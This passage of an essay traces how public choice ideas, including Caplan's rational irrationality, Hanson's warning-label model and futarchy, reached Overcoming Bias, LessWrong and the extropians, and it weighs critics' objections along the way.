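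Economists earn more than most people and have safer jobs, and their critics often accuse them of right-wing bias. The survey recorded each person's income, job security, party and ideology, so Caplan could estimate what otherwise average Americans would think if they had doctorates in economics. He called this hypothetical group the enlightened public. It mostly agreed with the economists rather than the ordinary public, so wealth and ideology did not fully explain the economists' opinions. Self-interest accounted for less than 20 percent of the gap between economists and the public, and adjusting for ideology widened the gap slightly because the typical economist was a moderate Democrat. After adjustment, 81 percent of economists and 23 percent of the public chose supply and demand as the explanation for petrol prices.

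The critics were partly right about self-interest, since Caplan found that people with secure jobs and rising incomes thought more like economists. But income level made a clear difference on only four questions, and on three of them richer people thought less like economists. Education had a much stronger effect. It mattered on 21 of the questions where economists had distinctive views, and on 19 of those it moved people towards the economists' views.

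These adjustments cannot show whether economists learned something false in graduate school. Economists' relaxed view of foreign competition now looks doubtful in at least one respect. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor and two colleagues estimated that imports from China explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. Trade can still make a country richer overall, but the public had some reason to worry about jobs. It is well established that economists and the public disagree. The Richmond Fed cites a later comparison by Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales, who found an average gap of 35 percentage points between the two groups on 19 questions.

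### A demand curve for false beliefs

Caplan explains the mistakes by rational irrationality, his term for indulging pleasant false beliefs when the believer loses almost nothing by being wrong. *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality* (Caplan 2001) treats irrationality as a good that people consume, like chocolate. Its price is whatever a person loses by holding the false belief, and demand for it falls as the price rises. People check their beliefs against the evidence when the price is high, but believe whatever they find most satisfying when it is close to zero.

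Suppose a man enjoys believing that imports make his country poorer, and the pleasure is worth $20 a year to him. A tariff he supports would cost each of 100 million households, including his own, $1,000 a year. If his vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the matter, voting on his belief costs him a hundredth of a cent on average, so he keeps it. Then he needs a new car, and a Japanese model is $3,000 cheaper than an equally good American one. Acting on his belief would now cost him far more than $20, so he buys the Japanese car.

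If a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of imposing a $100 billion cost, its expected cost is $10,000, nearly all of which falls on households other than the voter's. Caplan compares voters like this to polluters, who also get the benefit of an activity while other people bear most of the cost.

Caplan's theory explains why many voters who have never studied trade policy are sure that tariffs work. Rational ignorance does not explain this certainty, because a person who had simply decided not to study the subject ought to admit that he has no idea whether tariffs work.

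But the contrast between politics and private life is less sharp than the car example suggests. Some parents refuse to vaccinate their children, and some shoppers pay more for local food because they mistakenly believe it makes their town richer. If people act on false beliefs even when doing so substantially harms them or their families, moving a decision from voters to the market will not always make it more rational.

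### Voters who get what they ask for

In *Mises, Bastiat, Public Opinion, and Public Choice*, Caplan and Stringham (2005) break with the usual view in older public choice that voters are "right, but ignored". They argue that voters are "wrong, but heeded".

Olson would say that a food tariff survives because each consumer loses too little to notice it. Caplan asks why voters don't ban all tariffs at once with a constitutional amendment, which would spare them from watching each one. He answers that most voters want protection from foreign competition. Lobbyists still matter, but they work on issues where the public has no strong opinion. He says that ethanol producers might win a tax credit, but that no amount of lobbying would get petrol banned.

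Inefficient climate policy may not require lobbyists. Many economists think a carbon tax is the cheapest way to reduce emissions. Lucas and Tasić cite a survey in which more than 60 percent of American adults supported regulating power plants and requiring more efficient cars, but only 29 percent supported a carbon tax. A legislator who votes for these regulations instead of a carbon tax is therefore doing what voters want.

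Caplan argues in *The Logic of Collective Belief* that elections push politicians to act on the public's biases and also select politicians who sincerely share them. A candidate who understands why tariffs are harmful has to keep quiet about it, and she may still lose to someone who praises them with conviction.

Making legislators more answerable to the public makes sense if lobbyists are defeating the public's wishes, but it will make policy worse if, as Caplan argues, those wishes are the problem. He would instead leave more decisions to markets and teach more people economics. His theory is more hopeful about persuasion than Stigler's, since it implies that a change in public opinion would change policy.

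He also concedes that democracies usually adopt better policies than public opinion alone would suggest. He attributes this partly to higher turnout among educated people. But trade is freer than most voters seem to want, so politicians must sometimes ignore them.

### Ignorance or irrationality?

The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman raised the most basic objection before the book came out. In Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006), he suggested that Caplan was describing an economist's imaginary voter, who could easily learn the relevant economics but refuses to. Real voters, in his view, don't know the economics and may not realize there is anything to know. Friedman and Stephen Bennett went further in 2008 and called rational irrationality incoherent. They argued that nobody can hold an opinion while thinking it false, so mistaken voters haven't chosen to be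 wrong.

Caplan (2008), in *Reply to My Critics*, answers that choices can be partly deliberate. A drunk driver doesn't choose to crash, but he does choose to drink and then drive, and harsher penalties would make him less likely to do so. Similarly, a voter may refuse to listen to criticism of his opinions because it upsets him. Caplan also asks why a voter who has never heard the other side would have a firm opinion at all.

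This is a good defence of the idea's coherence, but it doesn't show that most of the public's mistakes arise this way. The 1996 survey didn't record why people held their beliefs. An experiment that Caplan cites may even count against him. In 1996 Gallup asked one group of Americans whether they favoured raising the minimum wage, and 81 percent did. It asked a second group whether they would favour it if fewer jobs were available to low-paid workers as a result, and only 40 percent did. Caplan takes this as evidence that beliefs about economics affect people's views on policy, which seems right. But if mentioning one drawback can halve support for a policy, many of its supporters were probably uninformed and not very attached to their beliefs.

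A more direct test is to make mistakes cost money and see whether people still make them. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and colleagues paid Americans small sums for correct answers to factual questions about politics, or for admitting that they didn't know. The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. This is what we would expect if there were a demand curve for false beliefs, although some of the unpaid respondents may have given answers they didn't believe to show support for their party.

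Bennett and Friedman also pointed out that the least informed voters tend to be the least ideological, while fanatics are usually well informed. Caplan agrees about the fanatics and compares them to theologians, who know far more about religion than the average believer and are often more extreme. He admits that his model doesn't specifically predict this pattern.

### How biased is the public?

Roderick Kiewiet and Andrea Mattozzi challenged Caplan with his own data. The 1996 survey asked whether trade agreements were good for the economy (2), made little difference (1) or were bad for it (0). The public's average answer was about 1.33, or mildly favourable. Caplan replies that this was only one question. In the same survey, 68 percent called the loss of jobs overseas a major problem and 54 percent said trade agreements had cost the United States jobs. He adds that his theory requires only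 that people underestimate the benefits of trade, which they could do while still thinking trade good on the whole.

Kiewiet and Mattozzi also asked how public opinion could explain an American duty on carbazole violet pigment 23, a dye that almost no voter has heard of. Caplan answers that voters decide the general direction of policy and leave such details to insiders. This concedes a good deal to Olson, because trade policy consists largely of such details.

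In *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995), Donald Wittman argued that political competition works about as well as market competition, since a politician who serves the public badly gives her rivals a chance to replace her. By 2008 he accepted that the public and economists disagreed about the economy, but he objected that this mattered only where they took opposite sides of an issue, not where they merely disagreed about how serious a problem was. Caplan replies that people who think a problem is major will demand more drastic action than people who think it is minor, and politicians will respond. He also calculates that economists and the public, with other characteristics held equal, differ by an average of 0.52 on the survey's scale from 0 to 2. The gap between very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans is only 0.30.

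That comparison is weaker than it looks because, as Caplan noted in 2001, the survey's questions were not chosen to divide the left from the right. A survey about abortion or gun control would have put the two parties much further apart. The political scientist Paul Quirk also noted that the public rates almost every problem as more serious than economists do, so some of the gap may reflect a general readiness to say "major". Caplan grants that this could explain the answers on regulation. The public gave overregulation a higher score than economists did, yet it ranked sixteenth of 18 problems by the public's scores and fifth by the economists'.

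Wittman also suspected that some economic beliefs were cover for prejudice, and that people who dislike immigrants say immigration harms the economy. Caplan tested this with data from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion poll. He first used left-right ideology to predict people's views on immigration policy, then added their beliefs about immigration's effect on growth. He reports that the beliefs mattered enormously and that ideology was no longer statistically significant. But his footnote gives ideology a t-statistic of 3.16, which would normally count as significant, though its estimated effect had fallen by about a third. Caplan's regression also can't rule out that some people believe immigration harms the economy because they dislike immigrants.

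### Reasoning in groups

Henry Farrell, Hugo Mercier and Melissa Schwartzberg challenge the inference that biased individuals will make bad collective decisions. In *Analytical Democratic Theory* (2022), they accept that people reasoning alone tend to look for arguments in favour of what they already think. But people are much better at judging other people's arguments, so a group whose members disagree can correct mistakes each would have made alone. In one well-known logic puzzle, people must work out which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. In one experiment, about a tenth of people solved it alone, while about three-quarters of small groups solved it after discussion.

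Caplan's 2008 replies came too early to address this argument, but his theory suggests an answer. People working on a puzzle want to get it right, and they can recognise the solution when someone explains it. A voter has little reason to seek out people who disagree with him, and he never learns from an election whether he was right about tariffs. Farrell and his colleagues don't claim that discussion always works, and they call for research into which kinds of groups reason well. Their argument seems strongest for juries and legislative committees, whose members have to listen to each other, and weakest for a national electorate.

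### What the rationalists took from the book

Robin Hanson is the clearest link between the book and the rationalist community, and his influence on Caplan is at least as visible as Caplan's on him. In the acknowledgements, Caplan writes that it took years of debate over lunch with Hanson, Cowen and Tabarrok to turn his raw ideas into a book. He also thanks Hanson for detailed comments on the manuscript. The 2001 paper on the survey credits Hanson with suggesting one of its statistical tests.

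Hanson presented the four biases to rationalist readers in an Overcoming Bias post, *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?*, which quoted Caplan's description at length. He objected to the word "bias". If people made these mistakes mainly because they were ignorant of economics, he wrote, he would rather call them "correlated errors" and keep "bias" for mistakes that take little effort to avoid.

This is close to Friedman's objection. Correlated errors defeat the miracle of aggregation whatever causes them, so Caplan's account of bad policy could survive without rational irrationality. But whether voters are ignorant or irrational matters to an expert who wants to warn them about a danger. Ignorant voters might listen to her, but voters who enjoy their mistakes would be much harder to persuade.

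There is less evidence that the book influenced other rationalists. None of the texts discussed here shows that Yudkowsky, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, or LessWrong's other writers drew on it. Yudkowsky's best-known essay on political reasoning, *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), doesn't mention Caplan and gives a different explanation. Yudkowsky argues that people become irrational about politics because they evolved in small groups where being on the losing side of an argument could be fatal, whereas Caplan's theory is that people reason badly about politics because their mistakes do them so little harm. A rationalist could therefore have acquired a low opinion of voters from Yudkowsky without reading Caplan.

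## Robin Hanson and the political posts on Overcoming Bias

Yudkowsky published *Politics is the Mind-Killer* on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. The two men shared the blog for more than two years and argued there about regulators, voters and bans. If the rationalists learned about public choice from any single source, it was probably this blog.

### The blog and its contributors

Overcoming Bias opened on 20 November 2006. Three days later a notice on another blog, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), described it as part of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and named Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hal Finney and Peter McCluskey among the people behind it. (Transhumanists hope to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans.) POSIWID's *Overcoming Bias* (2007) quotes the founders' statement of purpose, which was to put less effort into particular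 topics and more into the general question of how to be less biased.

The LessWrong wiki's page on *Overcoming Bias* lists 48 posts from the blog's first 25 days. Hanson wrote 24 of them, the cryptographer Finney 9, Yudkowsky 5, McCluskey 3 and Bostrom 2. Five of the posts were about prediction markets. The wiki's summaries mention public choice only once, in the entry for a post by McCluskey on paternalism (limiting people's choices for their own good).

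According to its own history, Overcoming Bias had a few dozen authors, though Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were already working on the dangers of AI when the blog began, and Bostrom later brought the subject to a wide audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

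Katja Grace, Robert Wiblin and Carl Shulman became co-bloggers only in 2012, after LessWrong had split off, although Shulman had contributed a guest post to the 2008 debate. The blog's early politics therefore came mostly from Hanson. Grace went on to co-found AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop. Wiblin became a leading figure at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Shulman has worked on AI risk for many years.

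### Why would a regulator ban what she could label?

Hanson had been thinking about bans for a decade by then. In *The "Would Have Banned" Label*, Hanson (1996), then a graduate student at the California Institute of Technology, proposed a law, perhaps a constitutional amendment, to stop regulators banning products that endanger only the people who use them. Regulators would instead mark the products they would have banned with a symbol, such as a skull and crossbones or a dead cat. Consumers who trusted the regulators would learn as much from the symbol as from a ban, and the rest could ignore it.

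If a warning label works at least as well as a ban, it is odd that regulators so often prefer the ban. Public choice theory offers explanations such as capture by established firms or officials' fear of blame. Hanson looked for an explanation that required neither. In *On Banning Drugs, Vitamins, etc* (1996), he told an email list that he had a model in which regulators ban products even though both regulators and consumers are rational. The model became the paper that got him his job at George Mason, and the *Journal of Public Economics* published it in 2003 as *Warning Labels as Cheap-Talk*.

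Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. This becomes a problem when the regulator and the consumer want slightly different things. Suppose a drug's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and a patient who knew the quality would take that number of pills a week. The regulator knows the quality but wants him to take one more pill a week than that, perhaps because treated patients infect fewer people.

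If patients believed exact scores, she would add a point to each, so they don't believe them. They can believe two rough labels, "poor" for drugs below 3 and "good" for the rest. Patients then take the average dose for the group, 1.5 pills of a poor drug and 6.5 of a good one. At a quality of exactly 3, she wants patients to take 4 pills, which is equally far from both doses, so she gains nothing by using the wrong label.

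If the regulator can also ban drugs, one possible outcome is that patients expect her to ban the worst ones and treat everything still on sale as endorsed. They take 6 pills of any permitted drug. She then bans every drug of quality below 2, because she wants patients to take fewer than 3 pills of those, which is closer to none than to 6. That is a fifth of all drugs, and she would have banned none of them if patients had known their quality. Patients' doses are off by 1.8 pills on average by their own standard, up from 1.45 with labels alone. By her standard they are off by 2.1, up from 1.65, so both sides would be better off if the law forbade bans.

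This regulator is well informed and public-spirited, and she would vote for an amendment that took away her own power. Hanson's remedy resembles Buchanan's, since both men wanted to change the rules instead of finding better officials. But Hanson diagnoses a different problem, which is that nobody can verify what the regulator says. In the terms of the bridge example, she is neither selfish nor ignorant.

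Caplan gives a simpler version in *Robin, Radon, and Regulation* on Bet On It. Safety regulators care about safety more than most people do, so when one of them calls a product a bad idea but leaves it on sale, buyers may conclude that it can't be very dangerous. This explains why such a regulator would ban things, but it doesn't show that the bans do harm. Explaining the model later on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that his main theorem covers advisers who want people to use more of a product than they would choose. For advisers who want people to use less, such as a government worried about drunk driving, he concludes instead that both sides gain if the government can't make the product compulsory. The paper is therefore not a general proof against drug bans.

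McCluskey (1996) objected to the model from the start, asking in a reply on the same email list why Hanson thought regulators would rather avoid such bans, since most people find it hard to believe that their own work is harming anyone. This objection was psychological, and within ten years Hanson was also using psychological arguments.

### The shops and the mother of five

In March 2007 Hanson was due to debate paternalism at George Mason with David Balan, another contributor to the blog. To prepare readers he posted *Paternalism Is About Bias*, which replaced the labels with shops that could sell anything the government would have banned, to customers who had passed a test showing they understood that regulators disapproved. Hanson thought governments don't allow such shops because people would use them. In his account, citizens suspect regulators of bias, and regulators suspect citizens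 of foolishly ignoring good advice. He argued that because everyone underestimates their own bias, regulators need evidence that would convince someone who didn't already trust them, and that paternalism without such evidence is arrogant.

This argument no longer includes the rational regulator of the 2003 paper, or any mention of budgets, lobbies or careers. It also depends on treating free sale as the default. A shopper who trusts his own judgement over the regulator's may have no better evidence than the regulator does. Soon after the debate, another writer on Overcoming Bias disagreed with Hanson and defended paternal policies, arguing that drug users and gamblers suffer from many biases.

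Yudkowsky first replied in a comment, which Notes from the Underground's *Some wisdom on paternalism* (2007) reprints. He wrote that the shops would hurt people whose only fault was being born stupid, but would also let patients use important medicines that the FDA would take another five years to approve. Some readers thought he was defending regulation. He answered them on 3 March in *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*, where he imagines a poorly educated mother of five who buys "Dr. Snakeoil's Sulfuric Acid Drink" for her arthritis and dies.

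He accepted much of the case for the shops and called three arguments for them excellent: individual liberty, "the career incentive of bureaucrats to prohibit everything", and the likelihood that legislators are as biased as anyone else. The second is a brief statement of the blame asymmetry. He neither explained it nor cited a source, so he presumably expected readers to know the idea already. By early 2007, then, he knew a standard public choice argument and thought it a good one, though it isn't clear from this sentence where he learned it.

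He rejected the claim, which he attributed to some libertarians, that people who buy dangerous products deserve what happens to them. If that were true, the shops would have no drawbacks. He also rejected the idea that regulators could learn to choose so well that regulation would have no drawbacks. A tough-minded supporter of the shops, he wrote, would admit that the mother didn't deserve to die but still keep the shops open because their benefits outweighed the harm. He did not try to calculate whether they did.

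The post is about how to argue, and Yudkowsky never says whether the shops should exist. When a commenter called Hal accused him of favouring regulation, Yudkowsky replied that he neither favoured it in this case nor really opposed it. He said he had started out as a libertarian and had become less political as he realised that his opinions would make no difference to policy and that he had other things to do.

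This is some of the most useful evidence in the exchange because it gives a reason for leaving politics alone that is unrelated to the character of regulators. The first half is close to Downs's view that a single citizen has almost no influence, and the second is about priorities. Someone who reasons this way could think highly of the FDA and still spend his time on mathematics.

Yudkowsky's explanation of why the public supports bans is also closer to Caplan's than to Stigler's. He suggested in his comment that people can't bear to think of themselves as uncompassionate, so they support regulation whatever its costs and benefits. Two weeks later, his post *Blue or Green on Regulation?* argued, according to a summary, that each side is often right about the terrible consequences of following the other's advice, which is an odd argument for a committed opponent of regulation to make.

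### Politics as a display of loyalty

Hanson's most quoted claim about government is the title of a September 2008 post, *Politics isn't about Policy*. It belongs to a list of similar slogans, including "Medicine isn't about Health" and "School isn't about Learning". He explains that in each case people give one purpose for what they do but are driven more by another. The claim is therefore compatible with people caring about policy to some extent.

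Hanson thinks national politics works much like a school election. Pupils vote eagerly for a class president although they have little idea what the president can do, because the result settles which groups have higher status. If a sports star wins, the other athletes gain status too. In his account, people want nationalised medicine so that poor sick people will feel cared for, and business deregulation as a mark of respect for hard-working businesspeople.

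In Olson's account, growers want a tariff because it pays each of them $80,000, and many other policies worth $80,000 would do as well. If Hanson is right, some growers would feel insulted by a welfare cheque for the same amount, and many people who have never farmed would support the tariff out of respect for farmers. Hanson also addresses turnout, which Downs's theory could not explain. He says that having a vote marks a person as somebody others must consider when they form coalitions. This better explains why people want the vote than why they take the trouble to use it.

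An economist writing for Econlib at first rejected the slogan because he looked for counterexamples and easily found them. Over the following years, he noticed Republicans opposing measures proposed by Democrats and later supporting similar ones from their own side, and Democrats doing the same. These reversals are hard to explain if people want particular policies, but less so if voters simply distrust how the other party would carry out a policy. The theory is also hard to test, because almost any policy can be read as a sign of respect for somebody.

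By 2009 Hanson was explaining politics through both display and ordinary political self-interest. In a passage that Caplan quotes for Econlib (2009), Hanson writes that politicians mainly want credit for appearing to do what voters like and want to avoid blame for what voters dislike. Because appearances are easier to change than results, he argues, they prefer complicated policies, which give them more chances to separate the credit from the blame. Hanson's politicians come from public choice, but his assumption that voters judge by appearances does not.

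### Pulling the rope sideways

Hanson's May 2007 post *Policy Tug-O-War* offers people who care about policy more hopeful advice than to stay out of politics, even if politics is mostly about loyalty. He pictures all possible policies as a space with thousands or millions of dimensions, of which the public argues about very few. He cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that a single left-right dimension explains 85 percent of the variation in congressional votes. He compares each familiar dispute to a tug-of-war, in which most people pick a side and pull to show which team they belong to.

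Hanson compares policy debate to a tug of war. He thinks an extra person on the rope makes little difference and should have little confidence that she is pulling the right way. She can do more by pulling sideways, towards a change that neither side has considered. On taxes, she would leave aside the overall rate and the share paid by the rich, and ask whether the government should tax leisure as well as labour, or tax height, or make this year's tax depend on last year's income. Few people will resist, but few will support her either, and both sides may suspect her of disloyalty. She therefore also needs a secure job and a relevant audience.

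Econlib (2007) recommended the post the same month, and a later LessWrong post, *Pulling the Rope Sideways*, called it "a sort of inspiring slogan" for changing policy. In *To Oppose Polarization, Tug Sideways*, Hanson later urged political commentators to take positions unrelated to the usual disputes.

The self-interest model is a reason to doubt that sideways pulls meet so little resistance. Partisans may not care about an obscure clause in the tax code, but the firms that benefit from it care a great deal. Olson and Stigler would expect organised groups to be strongest on the questions that the public ignores, such as the dye duty that Caplan's critics asked about. Hanson's advice should work best when no small group stands to lose much. This might be true of a new technology in its early years, before an industry exists to defend it.

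Whatever its limits, this advice from Hanson, the economist the rationalists read most, is about how to influence policy. Readers who followed it would have looked for neglected proposals and for officials willing to hear them.

### The essay that became a slogan

Yudkowsky posted *Politics is the Mind-Killer* in February 2007, two weeks before the argument about the shops. He gives the narrow advice that writers making a point about science or rationality should avoid examples from current politics, because readers will start defending their side and miss the point. If the point itself is political, he suggests using Louis XVI and the French Revolution.

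Yudkowsky complains about a standard example from artificial intelligence research. Its premises are that Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon was both, so a reasoning program has to decide whether Nixon was a pacifist. Any two conflicting rules would work equally well. Yudkowsky thinks whoever wrote the example chose Nixon for the pleasure of insulting Republicans, and that the insult distracts students and makes some of them feel unwelcome.

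He limited this advice in the essay itself. He wrote that politics is an important subject to which people should individually apply their rationality, but a terrible one to learn rationality on. He also wrote, "I'm not saying that I think we should be apolitical".

The title spread further than these qualifications. It sounds like a verdict on politics as a whole, and anyone could quote it in a comment thread to end a discussion. The essay's page lists later posts that link to it, including LessWrong's guidelines for posting (2017) and a moderators' notice about discussing elections (2020). Members also kept returning to the phrase. A January 2012 post is titled *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer*. In 2014 Rob Bensinger suggested calling politics "hard mode" instead, which presents it as a difficult skill that people can practise. In 2019 somebody asked in a post's title whether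 the slogan had itself been a mind-killer, and in 2025 *Politics is an EA blindspot* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Titles and links show that the slogan became part of the community's rules and that some members thought it had gone too far, but not how many people avoided political work because of it. Support for the rule isn't evidence of avoidance, since a moderator can believe that election threads make a website's discussions worse and still think that a minister would listen to good advice.

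Even the stretched version of the slogan is not a public choice argument. It leads people to stay out of politics because they fear what political argument would do to their own thinking, and that fear would apply just as strongly if every regulator were honest. Someone persuaded by Stigler stays out because he expects officials to ignore good advice or misuse it.

### Futarchy

Futarchy is the proposal that owes most to the economics. Hanson was circulating the idea by 2000 and published the full version in 2013 as *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which might combine factors such as income, health and leisure. Betting markets would then be used to decide which policies would raise it.

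Suppose the welfare measure runs from 0 to 100 and a legislator proposes a bill. Traders buy and sell two contracts, each of which pays $1 for every point of welfare five years later. Trades in the first contract are cancelled and refunded if the bill fails, and trades in the second if it passes. If the first contract sells for $62 and the second for $58, traders expect the bill to raise welfare by four points, so it becomes law.

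A trader who thinks the bill would leave welfare at 56 can sell the first contract at $62 and expect to make $6 on each one. If the bill passes and welfare reaches 66, she loses $4. Caplan's demand curve for false beliefs requires that voters lose almost nothing by being wrong, but this trader loses money in proportion to her error. Unlike Downs's voter, she also has a reason to study the bill.

The most common objection is that a rich interest could buy the answer it wanted. Suppose a company would gain $50 million from the bill, and the first contract would trade at $56 without manipulation, too low for the bill to pass. The company buys until the price reaches $62. It expects to lose $6 on each contract, so the scheme is profitable if it takes fewer than about 8.3 million contracts.

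Hanson replies that the more the company overpays, the more other traders gain by finding out what the bill would do and selling to it, which pushes the price back down. In 2009 he and the economist Ryan Oprea published a model in which a would-be manipulator can make prices more accurate, because his presence makes research more profitable. In an earlier laboratory experiment they ran with David Porter, manipulators failed to make prices less accurate. This is a good answer for a busy market, but it is weaker when few people understand the bill, or when the informed traders can't afford to tie up their money for five years.

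Contract prices can also reflect correlation rather than causation. If a government builds railways only when it privately knows that the economy is healthy, welfare will tend to be higher after it builds one, and the contracts will make railways look better than they are. Hanson replies that this happens only when the decision-makers know something the traders don't. Letting the decision-makers trade would help, and so would rejecting a few approved proposals at random. Both fixes seem sensible, although a legislature might find it hard to justify the random rejection of a good bill to voters.

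Buchanan would probably have asked who controls the welfare measure. Under futarchy, politicians no longer choose policies, but somebody still has to decide how to weigh years of life against income and collect the figures. Farmers who now lobby for a tariff would have reason to lobby for a measure that included the number of farms.

### The market that lasted until July 2003

Hanson had already seen a government reject a much smaller experiment. According to his George Mason University page, he was a principal architect of the Policy Analysis Market from 2001 to 2003. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, paid for it. Traders were to bet on political, economic and military developments in the Middle East, and officials could have used the prices as forecasts or ignored them.

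On 28 July 2003 two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the project as a plan to let people bet on terrorism and assassination. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before trading had begun. According to the Alignment Forum, Hanson attributed the cancellation to the controversy over Total Information Awareness, another DARPA programme run by the same office. That programme would have searched large collections of personal records for signs of terrorism.

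The speed of the decision fits the theory of blame. An official who kept the market would have had to defend it on television, while nobody would have blamed her for the forecasts lost by cancelling it. It also fits Hanson's later view that politicians react to how a policy looks. But some critics reasonably worried that a terrorist might profit from an attack he was planning, and a cautious official might have wanted to stop and check even if she gave no thought to her career.

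Hanson's later work suggests that disappointment with government does not always lead people to give up on it. He continued to propose new institutions and advise people on how to change policy. From 2010 to 2015 he helped design forecasting markets for IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services.

### What crossed over to LessWrong

Caplan thinks Hanson changed his mind about politics during these years. In the 2009 Econlib post, Caplan wrote that Hanson arrived at George Mason as a hard-line rational choice economist who insisted on "a story without fools" for every political event, and that a couple of years of arguing about irrational voters persuaded him otherwise. Caplan claims credit for the change, so he isn't neutral, but Hanson's publications fit his account. The model of bans, from 1996, has no fools in it, while the 2007 post on paternalism is about bias and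 the 2008 post on politics is about status.

Public choice appears on Overcoming Bias mainly in futarchy and in Hanson's remarks on credit and blame. The model of bans belongs to the same rational-choice tradition, although its regulator is not selfish in any ordinary sense. The other political posts, including nearly all of Yudkowsky's, are about psychology, with an occasional sentence of economics.

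LessWrong inherited more of the psychology. Yudkowsky moved there in early 2009 and, according to his website, copied his old posts across to give the new site some material. These included *Politics is the Mind-Killer* and *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*. Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as his personal blog, and his posts on loyalty and the tug-of-war stayed there. Someone who joined LessWrong in 2010 and read Yudkowsky's posts would have found many warnings about arguing in groups, but the two political essays had only one clause on regulators' incentives, about bureaucrats' careers.

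## Earlier libertarian roots and the LessWrong surveys

Yudkowsky told readers of Overcoming Bias in 2007 that he had started out as a libertarian, so he probably formed his first political opinions elsewhere. He likely formed them among the extropians, technology enthusiasts whose mailing list he and Hanson both posted to years before they shared a blog. If the extropians already distrusted government, the George Mason economists may only have given the rationalists better arguments for an opinion they already held.

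### The extropians

The extropians wanted to live indefinitely, settle space and increase their own intelligence. The Observer (1995) put them on its cover and listed an end to "the evils of big government and cellulite" among their hopes. Ben Goertzel, in *The Extropian Creed*, called their philosophy "libertarian transhumanism". *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* lists Bostrom, Hanson, Yudkowsky and Hal Finney as notable members, and all four later wrote for Overcoming Bias.

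Their president, the philosopher Max More, set out their shared views in *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996). He wrote that extropians were "skeptical of political solutions" and would "vigorously resist those who use the institutionalized coercion of the State" to impose their own judgments about which self-experiments were safe. He expected society to move beyond democracy to a system in which independent agents shared power, coordinated by markets.

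More's two reasons were that coercion is wrong even when it is meant to protect people, and that no group of experts could know enough to run an economy. He did not mention officials' careers, budgets or lobbyists. In the terms of the bridge example, his complaint is about ignorance, and it would apply equally to a regulator who cared only about the public.

His reading list supports the same conclusion. The next version, *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998), recommends Friedrich Hayek, Ronald Coase, Karl Popper and Ayn Rand, but neither Buchanan nor Tullock. It does include David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues for private courts and police partly on economic grounds, so some members may have met ideas close to public choice in that book.

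The 1998 version is milder about government. Max More doubted only "coercive political solutions", and he described law and government as means to happiness and progress. He also thanked "Nicholas Bostrom" for comments on drafts, seven years before Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute.

More's objection to safety rules doesn't apply easily to AI. He was defending people who take risks with their own bodies, whereas an AGI with the wrong goals could kill people who never agreed to the risk. An extropian could therefore support laws against dangerous AI without contradicting himself. He would need another argument to oppose them, such as that officials would never understand the technology well enough to regulate it.

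### Hanson among the libertarians

Hanson had been on the list since 1991, eight years before he joined George Mason, but he was an awkward member. On his home page, he refuses to adopt "Extropianism" or any other "ism" and gives his core politics as "I don't know". In February 1997 he warned another member that calling governments "evil" would not persuade anybody to get rid of them.

In September 2000 Finney argued on the list that libertarianism was a natural philosophy for extropians, because both were about removing limits. Hanson replied that he preferred standard economic theory, which "often, but far from always" supports libertarian conclusions, and that he usually sided with the economics when the two conflicted. By then he was at George Mason University, but he had learned much of his political economy elsewhere. His vita lists product bans and informed voters among the subjects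 of his 1998 Caltech dissertation.

Arguments on the list sometimes changed people's minds. In March 1998 Grant Sparks wrote that he had joined as a convinced transhumanist, and that the discussions had since changed some of his political views. Another member, quoted in a reply by Craig Presson, called the list's economics an "uncritical acceptance of dogma" from the 1920s.

Public choice also reached technology enthusiasts independently of Overcoming Bias. During the government's case against Microsoft, the journalist Declan McCullagh sent *Public choice theory and the politics of antitrust* (1998) to the cypherpunks, a mailing list about cryptography and privacy. In April 2005 somebody posted an essay by Buchanan on the origins of public choice to another list, hosted on the Extropy Institute's server. A programmer could have read about self-interested regulators on either list and been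 persuaded before reading Overcoming Bias.

### Technology founders and early donors

Many early rationalists worked in software, and those who disliked regulators might have picked up that attitude from colleagues. David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of technology companies for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019). Most supported higher taxes on the rich and liberal social policies, but they were much more hostile to regulation than other Democrats.

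Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who gave more than $1 million to Yudkowsky's institute, is the donor who best fits a libertarian explanation. In *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay for Cato Unbound, he wrote that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible" and put his hopes in technology instead of politics. But Yudkowsky was already trying to build a safe AI before Thiel's first gift, so Thiel cannot have given him the idea.

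Other donors had different politics. Elon Musk called for regulatory oversight of AI in October 2014, but most of the $10 million he gave for AI safety research a few months later went to technical projects.

### What LessWrong's members called themselves

LessWrong has surveyed its readers since 2009. Alexander ran the early surveys and reported the first in *Survey Results*. He offered five political labels (libertarian, liberal, socialist, conservative and communist). Of the 166 respondents, 28 gave no usable answer, and some of those 28 sent him manifestos instead.

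Later surveys asked people to pick the political description that fit them best. In *SSC Survey*, a questionnaire for readers of his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander wrote, "With which of these political descriptions do you most identify?" He asked readers not to complain about the options, because they had to match LessWrong's. The table gives the results for seven years.

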